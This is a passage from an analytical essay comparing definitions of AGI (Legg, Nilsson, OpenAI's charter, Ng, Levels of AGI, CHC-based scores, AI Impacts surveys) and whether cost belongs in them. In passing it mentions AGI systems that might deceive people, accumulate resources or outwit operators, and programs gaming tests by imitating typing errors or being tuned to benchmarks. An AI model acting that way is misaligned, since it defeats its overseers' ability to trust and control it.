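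For a practical test, Legg and Hutter propose running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable substitute. The substitutes they mention count the running time, as well as the length, of the program that describes the environment. The score would therefore depend partly on the computing time each environment needs, but the agent itself could still use any amount of computing without penalty.

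### No mark for AGI on the scale

Υ ranks agents from those that act at random up to AIXI, with no score above which an agent counts as generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter could not say where people would rank. They point out that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so a person might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, and only experiments could show whether this is so. The threshold therefore can't be set at the human score, because nobody knows what that score is.

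The formula therefore does not determine what Legg means by AGI. Someone could accept Υ as a measure of intelligence and still reserve the word "AGI" for machines that score highly and also cost less than a person's salary. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as loose theoretical background, in a way they call "not literal", and they define AGI separately, by comparison with people.

### Legg's statements from 2009 to 2026

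Legg's early forecasts refer only to human-level AI. Al Fin's blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (December 2009) reported that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. Legg also predicted that computers capable of 10^18 operations a second would be commonplace by 2020. Commonplace computers are affordable, so the cost of computing probably influenced when he expected human-level AI, but the forecast as reported did not make low cost a condition for reaching it.

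At the end of 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast for "human level AGI" unchanged, and that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. By "proto-AGI" he meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. A system that met this description might still be unable to do any job.

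By 2023 Legg was defining AGI more exactly, writing on Twitter that he meant better than "typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". Under this definition, following the plot of a film counts as much as processing an invoice. The definition includes no condition on what the machine costs or whether anyone uses it.

In December 2025, Legg distinguished *minimal AGI* from *full AGI* in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory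 or composing a symphony. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

Legg also proposed a two-stage test. A system first has to pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then search for weak points for months, with access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies as AGI only if they find none. As The Decoder reports them, neither stage sets a price limit or requires that anyone would pay for the tasks.

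The one possible reference to the labour market is in an unsigned profile, Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, which claims that he calls minimal AGI the "minimum wage job" level. This is weak evidence that he used the phrase, and even if he did, it most naturally describes how demanding the tasks are. It would be a cost condition only if he had also said that the machine must work for the minimum wage or less.

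The 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which its glossary labels "(Minimal)". It uses the median of people today because better tools and education would otherwise keep raising the standard. A cost condition would also need a fixed date, because wages change.

The report discusses cost at length elsewhere. It estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and describes how work that only a few can afford now could become an ordinary commodity. It treats this as a change in how widely people can use a given ability, with no effect on whether a system is an AGI. Legg, Imas and Koh also keep the price of AI separate from the definition of minimal AGI in an economic model they published in 2026.

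The report does include speed in its definition of artificial *super*intelligence (ASI). An ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The report sets no such speed condition for AGI.

### Did Legg lower the bar?

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Legg of "a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goal posts". Marcus thought the new standard, merely beating typical people, was far less ambitious than the definition he had proposed some 18 months earlier, an intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He had discussed that definition with Legg at the time and recalls no controversy. Around then he also offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI with five criteria, two of which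 were beyond ordinary untrained people. He says the field generally found the criteria reasonable.

Legg had already replied to this in the post. He wrote that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would not pass it, and that this showed how much progress AI had made.

Setting his statements side by side makes it easier to see what changed:

| Date | Which tasks | What level |
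|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2011 | Not specified | "Human level" |
| 2023 | Virtually all cognitive tasks people can typically do | Better than typical |
| December 2025, minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Able to do them |
| December 2025, full AGI | The whole range of human cognition | Includes exceptional achievements |
| 2026, with Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly median |

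The early statements give Marcus little support, because "human level" could mean a typical person or an expert. The later ones support him somewhat, since "virtually all" became "most" and "better than typical" became "roughly median" between 2023 and 2026. But Legg was one of fourteen authors in 2026, so the looser wording may not have been his choice.

Marcus is right that Legg's minimum for using the word "AGI" is lower than the one Marcus proposed. But Legg makes this explicit in his 2025 version, and he keeps the more ambitious standard under the name "full AGI". His proposed test is also harder than the bare definition suggests, because teams with full access to the system would spend months searching for failures. Marcus's main worry in 2023 was that machines do well on benchmarks by exploiting statistical shortcuts or memorised answers, then fail at things people find easy, such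 as learning the rules of chess from a short explanation. The search should expose many failures of that kind, which answers part of his complaint about reliability.

None of these changes concerns money. Legg and Marcus disagree about which people a machine must match, on how many tasks, and how reliably, and neither considers what the machine costs or whether people are paid to do its tasks. Marcus comes closest when he says he would never buy a calculator that was only better than the average human at arithmetic. But he objects to the calculator's wrong answers, which a lower price would not fix.

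## Usefulness: should only paid work count?

Legg counts every cognitive task that people typically do, paid or unpaid. Under a rival approach, only paid work counts. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, turned it into a test in 2005, and OpenAI's charter later made the approach famous.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". In the central passage, quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, a program passes if it can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI.

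He gave a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, an online list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson (2008) in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The sample includes paralegals, proofreaders and marriage counsellors, but also dishwashers, roofer's helpers and home health aides. The 10,000-dollar system would fail a good part of this test because it does only desk work.

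Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody could ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them, though no single human does. MIRI suggests giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, and doubts that any one person could pass a long list of such exams. It defends the proposal by arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train much faster.

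Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, then required only the ability to automate them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a summary in which Nilsson claims that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. The reverse does not follow, because a machine that can do most paid tasks might still fall short of human level in other ways. Nilsson was aware of at least one such gap, since he argued in the same passage against reaching the goal with special-purpose programs. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs.

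Adams and eleven co-authors, including Goertzel, adopted Nilsson's goal as a "pragmatic" one because they thought human intelligence too varied to measure in fine detail. Goertzel's own definitions don't mention paid work, so he could evidently accept it as a yardstick without making it part of what "AGI" means.

### The wording of OpenAI's charter

*The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (The Next Web, April 2018) reported on OpenAI's new charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the terms in this definition are open to interpretation.

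"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. OpenAI cofounders Brockman and Sutskever used a looser phrase, "automated systems", in *The OpenAI Mission*. A payroll program, for example, is automated but hardly autonomous. "Systems" is plural in both versions, so a set of different machines could arguably qualify together.

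OpenAI's definition requires the machine to "outperform" humans, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. But OpenAI does not specify which humans, and outperforming a typical tax accountant is much easier than outperforming the best one.

Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work can depend on whether work is measured by the number of workers or by their pay. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 earn $30,000 a year and 40 earn $90,000. A system that outperforms only the lower-paid group outperforms 60 percent of workers, but that group earns only a third of total wages.

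"Economically valuable work" usually means paid work, although an economist could also value unpaid housework by asking what a cleaner would charge. Read literally, the phrase includes physical jobs such as roofing. In "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since the closure came three years after OpenAI's charter and a company can drop a line of research for many reasons.

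These words don't limit what the machine may cost to run. "Valuable" describes the work, and what people pay for the work is separate from the machine's running cost. People ordinarily say that one surgeon outperforms another when her patients do better, whatever her fee, so "outperform" would bring in cost only if it were taken to mean more output per dollar. Anyone who wants the definition to require low cost has to add that condition, as the HLMI surveys do.

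OpenAI has not always used this definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define the term. He wants to make AI infrastructure much cheaper in order to spread prosperity, but he does not use low cost as a test of whether AGI exists.

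### How the charter scores as a public standard

Aguilera Briones rated several definitions low, partial or high on five criteria, each of which concerns whether outsiders could use the definition to settle a claim:

- Can competent parties turn it into a test and agree on the outcome?
- Does it require breadth across quite different domains, chosen in advance?
- Does it make clear whether the system must act autonomously?
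- Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which humans?
- Does the same rule give comparable verdicts over time?

The charter's definition gets "partial" on all five. For example, it covers many domains but leaves the exact list of occupations to whoever applies it. The rating for autonomy is debatable. Aguilera Briones objects that the definition leaves its position on autonomy unstated, but it opens with "highly autonomous". "Partial" is still a fair rating because "highly" is vague.

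A looser claim, that a system is AGI because it beats humans at cognitive tasks, scores worse. It rates low on breadth and comparison because the person making the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans, and low on autonomy because it leaves that out. So referring to paid work does make it somewhat harder to interpret a definition however one likes. But these ratings come from one researcher, Aguilera Briones, who accepts that others need to repeat the exercise before anyone relies on it.

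A separate audit covers who wrote a definition, who gains if a system is judged to meet it, and who certifies that judgment. OpenAI wrote its own definition and raises money on the prospect of building AGI. Aguilera Briones doesn't think such an interest invalidates a definition, but it is a reason for someone else to do the certifying.

### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test that resembles a remote worker's first days in a job. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a multi-day experience and does not reveal it beforehand. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take real calls and receive regular feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

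Ng's reasons mostly concern cheating. When the Loebner Prize competition ran the original Turing test, programs did well by imitating human typing errors. Developers of AI models also tune them, at least indirectly, to published benchmarks. A secret task is harder to prepare for, and a judge who can choose any task can check how general the machine's abilities are. Passing one task would not show much generality, so the test works only if judges choose from a wide range of tasks or run it many times.

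Ng still considers AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human can" a reasonable definition of AGI. Paid work is part of his test but not of that definition. He also sets no limit on the machine's cost, so the $10,000 system could take the test and would probably pass.

### The argument for counting paid work

The case for putting paid work into the definition itself has three premises:

1. AGI matters mainly because of what it would do to work.
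2. Paid jobs draw on a wide range of mental abilities.
3. Employers' standards are hard to fake.

So, the argument goes, "AGI" should mean a machine that can do most paid jobs.

The effect on work is a large part of why people care about AGI. amistrongeryet's *Beyond the Turing Test* says the key question about AI is whether it can "hold down a job". But it is not the only reason. Morris and colleagues list others, including military advantage and the possibility that AGI systems would deceive people, accumulate resources or improve themselves. A machine that could outwit its operators would be dangerous even if it could not do most jobs.

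The claim about breadth is stronger. Even the jobs in Nilsson's short sample require legal reasoning, programming, spatial knowledge, salesmanship and the tact to counsel an unhappy couple. Few psychological test batteries test all of these in practice. Jobs also combine abilities over weeks or months. For example, an event planner may have to remember in June what a client said in March.

It is hard to fake meeting an employer's standards because customers notice bad work. If a firm's software files incorrect tax returns, for example, the firm will hear from the tax office. But this check works only if somebody uses the machine. If a definition requires only that a machine *could* do a job, as Nilsson's revised version does, someone has to judge this beforehand with an exam, and developers can prepare their machines for exams. Ng partly addresses this problem by keeping the tasks secret.

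Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. The breadth of jobs and the strictness of employers make success at work good evidence of general intelligence, just as a high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever without being the fever itself. Anyone who wants to make paid work part of the definition has to show either that there is no underlying trait or that the trait doesn't matter.

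4gravitons put forward the view of AGI as a kind of product in reply to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology. Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. She thinks the term refers to nothing real and that researchers should study particular capabilities instead. 4gravitons largely agrees, arguing that computers differ in memory, speed and algorithms, and that people mostly rely on heuristics, which are fast but unreliable methods that each work only for some problems.

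A product can be useful without doing everything. In the 1960s, offices employed large numbers of people, mostly women, to process words. The word processor radically changed that work without covering everything a secretary did, and nobody had to discover a single mental faculty behind word processing to build it. 4gravitons thinks AGI could similarly be a package that covers enough tasks for human intelligence to stop being "economically viable". Economic viability depends on cost as well as usefulness.

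4gravitons observes that a decent number of intellectual tasks "seem to come bundled together" but doesn't explain why, which is the weak point of the argument. If a system that learns to draft contracts also gets better at handling complaints, both tasks probably draw on a shared ability, and that is much of what people meant by general intelligence. If the tasks have nothing in common, the bundle is whatever a company chooses to sell, and "AGI" is a marketing category. The argument therefore requires the bundle to be real and its most natural explanation to be false.

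### Objections, and how far the replies succeed

**Economic value isn't a property of a mind.** What people pay for depends on fashion, law and the supply of workers. If a rich enthusiast began paying thousands of people to solve crosswords, solving them would become economically valuable, although nobody's intelligence would have changed. A defender of an economic definition can answer that payment only selects the tasks, and this reply works as long as the list of tasks stays fixed. Which plants are edible depends on who is eating, but once botanists have listed them, whether a field contains any is a fact about the field. In the same way, whether a system can do every job on a fixed list is a fact about the system.

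One objection to counting only paid work is that it leaves out unpaid abilities. Morris and colleagues name artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as abilities that may have no well-defined economic value. But they also note that creativity can produce books and films that sell, and that emotional intelligence may help someone succeed as a chief executive. It is hard to name a mental ability that no job uses. Marcus's five tests of AGI, which Morris and colleagues list, all involve things some people do for a living. Working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs are clearly jobs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols is specialist work. The other two are understanding a film and understanding a novel, which most people do for pleasure but reviewers and editors do for money.

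The word "most" is a bigger problem than the restriction to paid work. A system could pass the charter's test while failing at every job that involves caring for people, as long as those jobs were a minority. So even an ability that some paid work requires may not affect whether a system counts as AGI.

**The list of paid tasks changes.** Agriculture made up 70 percent of the world's work in the early 1900s, according to *AGI Defined*, an article in Ng's newsletter. The article's joke is that OpenAI's definition, if written then, would have described the internal combustion engine. The joke isn't quite fair, because a tractor needs a driver and so isn't highly autonomous. But a collection of driverless farm machines could have met the definition in 1900, and nobody would think of those machines as generally intelligent.

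The list can also move in the opposite direction. Suppose people do 100 kinds of paid task and machines learn 60 of them. Employers stop paying people for those 60, and 20 new kinds of human work appear. People now do 60 kinds of paid task, and machines can do none of them. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people currently do for pay, tasks stop counting once machines take them over, so machines can keep learning paid tasks without getting closer to AGI.

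Defenders can avoid this second problem by tying the list of jobs to a date. Aguilera Briones mentions one such threshold from forecasting work, the ability to automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025. A date keeps the list from changing, but someone could still build machines specifically for the jobs on it.

**A collection of narrow programs might pass.** A more serious objection is that a separate program for every existing occupation would satisfy the charter, as the example of MIRI's Kludge AI showed. Nilsson raised the same doubt in his 2008 lecture, asking whether some combination of skills such as game playing, speech recognition and expert judgement would "add up to" human-level AI.

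One reply is that nobody could build such a collection in practice. According to a passage in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, tasks are changing ever more rapidly, so AI needs general abilities rather than specialised skills to gain an economic advantage over human labour. This is plausible for a whole economy, but it's a prediction about engineering and markets, and a definition should classify systems correctly even if the prediction fails.

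A better reply is to add a requirement to learn. Adams and colleagues require that a system handle new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Their example is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to rewrite large parts of it to use its technology in insurance or a call centre. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Nilsson's "educable" systems and the training period in Ng's test serve the same purpose. The charter has no such requirement, and adding one would greatly weaken this objection, but it would also mean accepting that doing paid work is not enough to make a system AGI.

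Morris and colleagues read the charter as implying that someone must deploy the system to realise its economic value. They propose that a definition should instead focus on "potential, not deployment", so a system would qualify by showing that it can do the required tasks at the required level. But the charter's wording does not clearly conflict with this, since a system can outperform accountants in a trial before any firm uses it. Nilsson's revision also allows for that. The objection does apply to definitions that require actual profits or lost jobs.

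### "Levels of AGI": useful tasks, paid or unpaid

Morris and colleagues studied nine existing definitions of AGI and wanted to keep the focus on real tasks without requiring that those tasks be paid work. They argue that an AGI benchmark should use tasks that people value, and that social and artistic value should count alongside economic value. Such a benchmark could include mediating a family quarrel as well as preparing a tax return.

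Their scheme rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The performance levels compare it with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a machine that writes English is measured against people who are fluent and literate in English.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
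| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system is a "Competent AGI" if it reaches the second level on most cognitive tasks. It must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it doesn't need a body. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent" fits most older conceptions of AGI, including Legg's, and that OpenAI's definition is closer to "Exceptional". On their reading, counting paid work doesn't lower the bar. This conclusion depends on taking "outperform humans" to mean beating nearly all skilled workers, which is one possible meaning of OpenAI's sentence, but not the only one.

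They don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass, and they call for a "living benchmark" to which people can keep adding. *Unsocial Intelligence* classes their proposal, and that of Adams and colleagues, among "purportedly deflationary" accounts, which start from apparently neutral aims such as a shared language for comparing systems. "Purportedly" is apt, because someone has to decide which tasks people value and how much each counts. Market prices are at least a public measure of this, however crude.

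### Two lists of mental abilities

A definition can avoid the choice of tasks by testing the abilities behind them. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors published in October 2025, uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and gives each a weight of 10 percent. Psychologists built this theory over a century by giving people many different tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities has parts with their own tests. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2 percent each. The points add up to an "AGI score", and 100 percent means AGI.

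| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old by now, so their scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging the current state of AI. The method's main strength is exposing gaps in a model's abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

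Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They leave out specialised knowledge that employers value, and they do not present their score as a direct predictor of automation.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, proposes a different list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

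Burnell and colleagues propose a three-step procedure. Researchers first test a system on many tasks for each of ten faculties, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. This gives a profile instead of a single score. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not set a threshold for AGI.

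They also quote Gubrud's 1997 definition without "industrial or military", the words that tied it to useful work. As quoted, it covers any "phase of operations".

### What a test of abilities misses about work

Both lists treat abilities as important without measuring how much each one matters for getting anything done. In the scheme of Hendrycks and his co-authors, a system with full marks except for a zero in auditory processing, which includes recognising speech, scores 90 percent. So does a system whose only zero is in long-term memory storage. Neither counts as AGI, but an employer would find the first far more useful. It could still do a bookkeeper's job, using emails instead of phone calls, while the second would have to learn the firm's customers and procedures again every morning.

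Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter for some real tasks, so that a system that can't plan would struggle with long projects, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate these links. They also insist that anyone who deploys a system must test it on the actual work, and that these are the tests that help predict economic effects.

Their human sample creates another gap, because an adult of median ability with a secondary education can't audit a company. A system could therefore beat the median on all ten faculties and still be unable to do an auditor's job. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a bright school leaver can't do an audit either, and people don't conclude that she lacks general intelligence. But someone who wants to know whether machines can already do audits can't find out from the machines' profiles.

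### Two test cases

A mind could excel at everything people do without pay but be unable to do most paid jobs. It could comfort a friend, settle a family quarrel, follow a long novel, invent games for children and learn a language for fun. It would probably count as an AGI under the ability definitions, but it would not under the charter's.

The case is hard to keep coherent. Comforting friends is close to what counsellors do, and inventing games is what game designers do. A mind that learns languages for fun could presumably learn to process insurance claims. If it couldn't, even after training, we would start to doubt that it was superb at everything unpaid. The abilities people use at work and at home overlap so much that the restriction to paid work excludes few real candidates.

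For a cleaner example, suppose a society abolishes wages and everyone works as a volunteer. If "economically valuable" means paid, the charter's list of tasks is now empty and no system could qualify as AGI, even though every mind is as capable as before. A list of tasks fixed at a given date also solves this problem, but only because tasks stay on it whether or not anyone still pays for them.

The reverse case is a system that does 90 of an economy's 100 kinds of job better than people but can't learn a new one. It passes the charter's test. On Nilsson's measure it is 90% of the way to human-level AI, although it is not the educable system he wanted. It fails Ng's test once a judge chooses an unfamiliar job, and it cannot be a Competent AGI because Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills. Burnell and colleagues would find a severe weakness in learning.

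This case is much easier to imagine, and it divides the definitions more sharply. Such a system could put most of the workforce out of a job, so a government that put off preparing for unemployment until a machine could learn would act too late. It would still be a mistake to call the system generally intelligent, because it could not learn a new occupation as a person would if theirs disappeared. Suppose that each year five of the jobs it can do disappear and five new kinds of job replace them. After eight years it can do only 50 of the 100, which is no longer most of them. Under the charter's definition, if that isn't tied to the jobs of a particular date, the system would have stopped being an AGI even though it had not changed.

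## Cheapness: must an AGI cost less than a human worker?

A machine that could do every job, and learn new ones, might still cost far more than the people who do those jobs now. OpenAI's charter, Nilsson's employment test and "Levels of AGI" set no limit on cost. Most definitions that do set one come from people who try to forecast when AGI will arrive.

### Definitions that state a price

The clearest definition with a cost limit is in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, which Tom Davidson wrote in 2021 as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He uses "AGI" for one or more computer programs that can perform "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human", and "for no more money than it would cost for a human to do it". A program that cost the same as a human worker would meet the cost condition. Because Davidson allows for several programs, a collection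 of specialised ones could also count as AGI.

A footnote to an Open Philanthropy contest that closed in May 2023 gives a looser version. It describes AGI as "something like" AI that people can train "quickly and affordably" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". This version also limits the cost of training, which Davidson doesn't mention. "Strategically valuable" tasks again include the kind of military work that Gubrud had in mind in 1997.

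High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, has the strictest condition. It requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives this version, which was used in 2022 and 2023. The wording goes back to the first survey, in 2016, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents were asked to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member.

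Some respondents instead answered a question about "full automation of labor". An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation means that every occupation has reached that point. The same instruction about feasibility applies, and Grace and colleagues add that it is enough if such machines "could be built".

| Definition | Which tasks | How well | At what price |
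|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task | As well as any human | No more than a human would cost |
| Open Philanthropy's contest | Nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks | Not stated | Roughly human cost or less |
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | Every task | Better than human workers | Less than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Less than human workers |

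A machine that did every job slightly better than people at the same price would be an AGI by Davidson's definition, but not HLMI. A machine that was just as good as people at a tenth of the price would not be HLMI either. HLMI also covers physical work, such as roofing, so it is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI even without its price requirement.

Some people use HLMI as a stand-in for AGI, although AI Impacts doesn't present it as a definition of AGI. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 HLMI date in its review of surveys on "AGI-related milestones". A reader who takes that date as a forecast for AGI adopts a cost condition, perhaps without noticing.

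The abbreviation makes this worse, because its earlier definition did not mention cost. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of experts in 2012 and 2013, defined a "high-level machine intelligence" as one that can carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The 10,000-dollar system would probably meet that definition if most professions are desk jobs, but it would fail the later one on price alone.

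### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, most recently in December 2024, but it did not publish that edition until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that edition's main results. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of each milestone. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

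| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest figures come from 1,580 respondents, after AI Impacts sent invitations to almost 20,000 email addresses. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, a long time in this field.

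The gap between the two columns is odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should seemingly be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they suggest that the wording may have affected people's answers. They also mention that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that only the question about full automation came after questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

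The price clause can't explain the difference, because both questions contain it. None of these surveys isolates the clause's effect. Comparing the AI Impacts results with Müller and Bostrom's wouldn't isolate it either, because the questions also differ in scope ("every task" versus "most human professions") and in the standard of comparison ("human workers" versus a "typical human"). A third survey, from 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used yet another definition, this one of "human-level machine intelligence".

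In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks. They defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, with no mention of human wages. So the question about when AI could replicate a machine learning paper had no cost condition, while the question about when it could replace an AI researcher did. The two predictions are hard to compare, though, because replicating a paper is only a small part of a researcher's job, and Grace and colleagues warn that the different question formats may have influenced the answers.

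A survey could easily test how the cost condition affects forecasts by asking a random half of its respondents the HLMI question as it stands and the other half the same question without "and more cheaply". AI Impacts already splits its respondents to test other wording. In 2023, people asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while people asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. If so small a change in wording can double the waiting time, the effect of removing the cost condition is hard to predict without testing it.

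### The cost condition as a formula

"More cheaply" needs some arithmetic, because a machine may need several attempts and someone has to check its work. Let *c* be the cost of running the machine once on a task, *v* the cost of checking the result, and *p* the probability that the result is right. Then

cost per accepted result = (c + v) / p

Dividing by *p* accounts for repeated attempts, because a machine that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. At 80 percent, that is 1.25 attempts, and the owner pays for a run and a check each time.

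Suppose a person does a task in eight hours at 60 dollars an hour, for 480 dollars. A machine costs 5,000 dollars per run, a person takes one hour to check each result, and 80 percent of results are right. Each correct result from the machine then costs an average of (5,000 + 60) / 0.8 = 6,325 dollars, about 13 times the human's cost. At a wage of 6 dollars an hour, the human costs 48 dollars and the machine costs (5,000 + 6) / 0.8 = 6,257.50 dollars, about 130 times as much.

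This machine fails under both wages, but a cheaper one can pass under one wage and fail under the other:

| | Wage of $60 an hour | Wage of $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human, eight hours | $480 | $48 |
| Machine at $5,000 a run | $6,325 | $6,257.50 |
| Machine at $100 a run | $200 | $132.50 |
| Highest price per run that meets the condition | $324 | $32.40 |

If the machine were right only one time in ten, checking its work at the higher wage would cost 600 dollars per accepted result, so the machine would fail the cost condition even if running it were free. A cost condition therefore implicitly requires reliability, a requirement that many capability definitions state only vaguely.

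The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that attempts are independent, so a machine that fails once is just as likely to succeed on the next try. Real systems often fail at the same point every time. Suppose the 80 percent means that the machine always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20. The formula still gives 200 dollars for the machine at 100 dollars a run, but no amount of spending on reruns would produce a right answer for those 20 tasks, because the machine lacks the capability to do them.

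The second assumption is that the check is reliable. When a checker lets a wrong tax return through, the firm pays for it later, and *v* doesn't include that cost. The comparison above also favors the human, because it assumes the human is always right and needs no checking. If the human's work needed the same one-hour check and were right 90 percent of the time, it would cost (480 + 60) / 0.9 = 600 dollars, and the machine could cost up to 420 dollars a run.

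Anyone who applies the condition also has to decide which costs to include. Employers pay for taxes, offices and training as well as wages, and a developer has to recover the cost of training its model. If the model's training is included, whether the machine counts as an AGI could depend on how many customers it has. Suppose training cost 2 billion dollars. Spread over 10 million tasks, it would add 200 dollars to each, and the machine at 100 dollars a run would cost 400 dollars per result, which is still less than the human's 480. Spread over 5 million tasks, training would add 400 dollars, and the machine would cost more than the human, at 600 dollars per result.

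The words "every task" in the HLMI definition create another difficulty. A system that costs 40 dollars for each hour of human work it replaces is cheaper than a lawyer but more expensive than a data-entry clerk who earns 6 dollars an hour, and the definition requires it to be cheaper than both. A machine could therefore fall short of HLMI only because it costs too much to use for an easy, badly paid task, which is an odd thing for a test of high-level intelligence to depend on.

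### Why include a price at all

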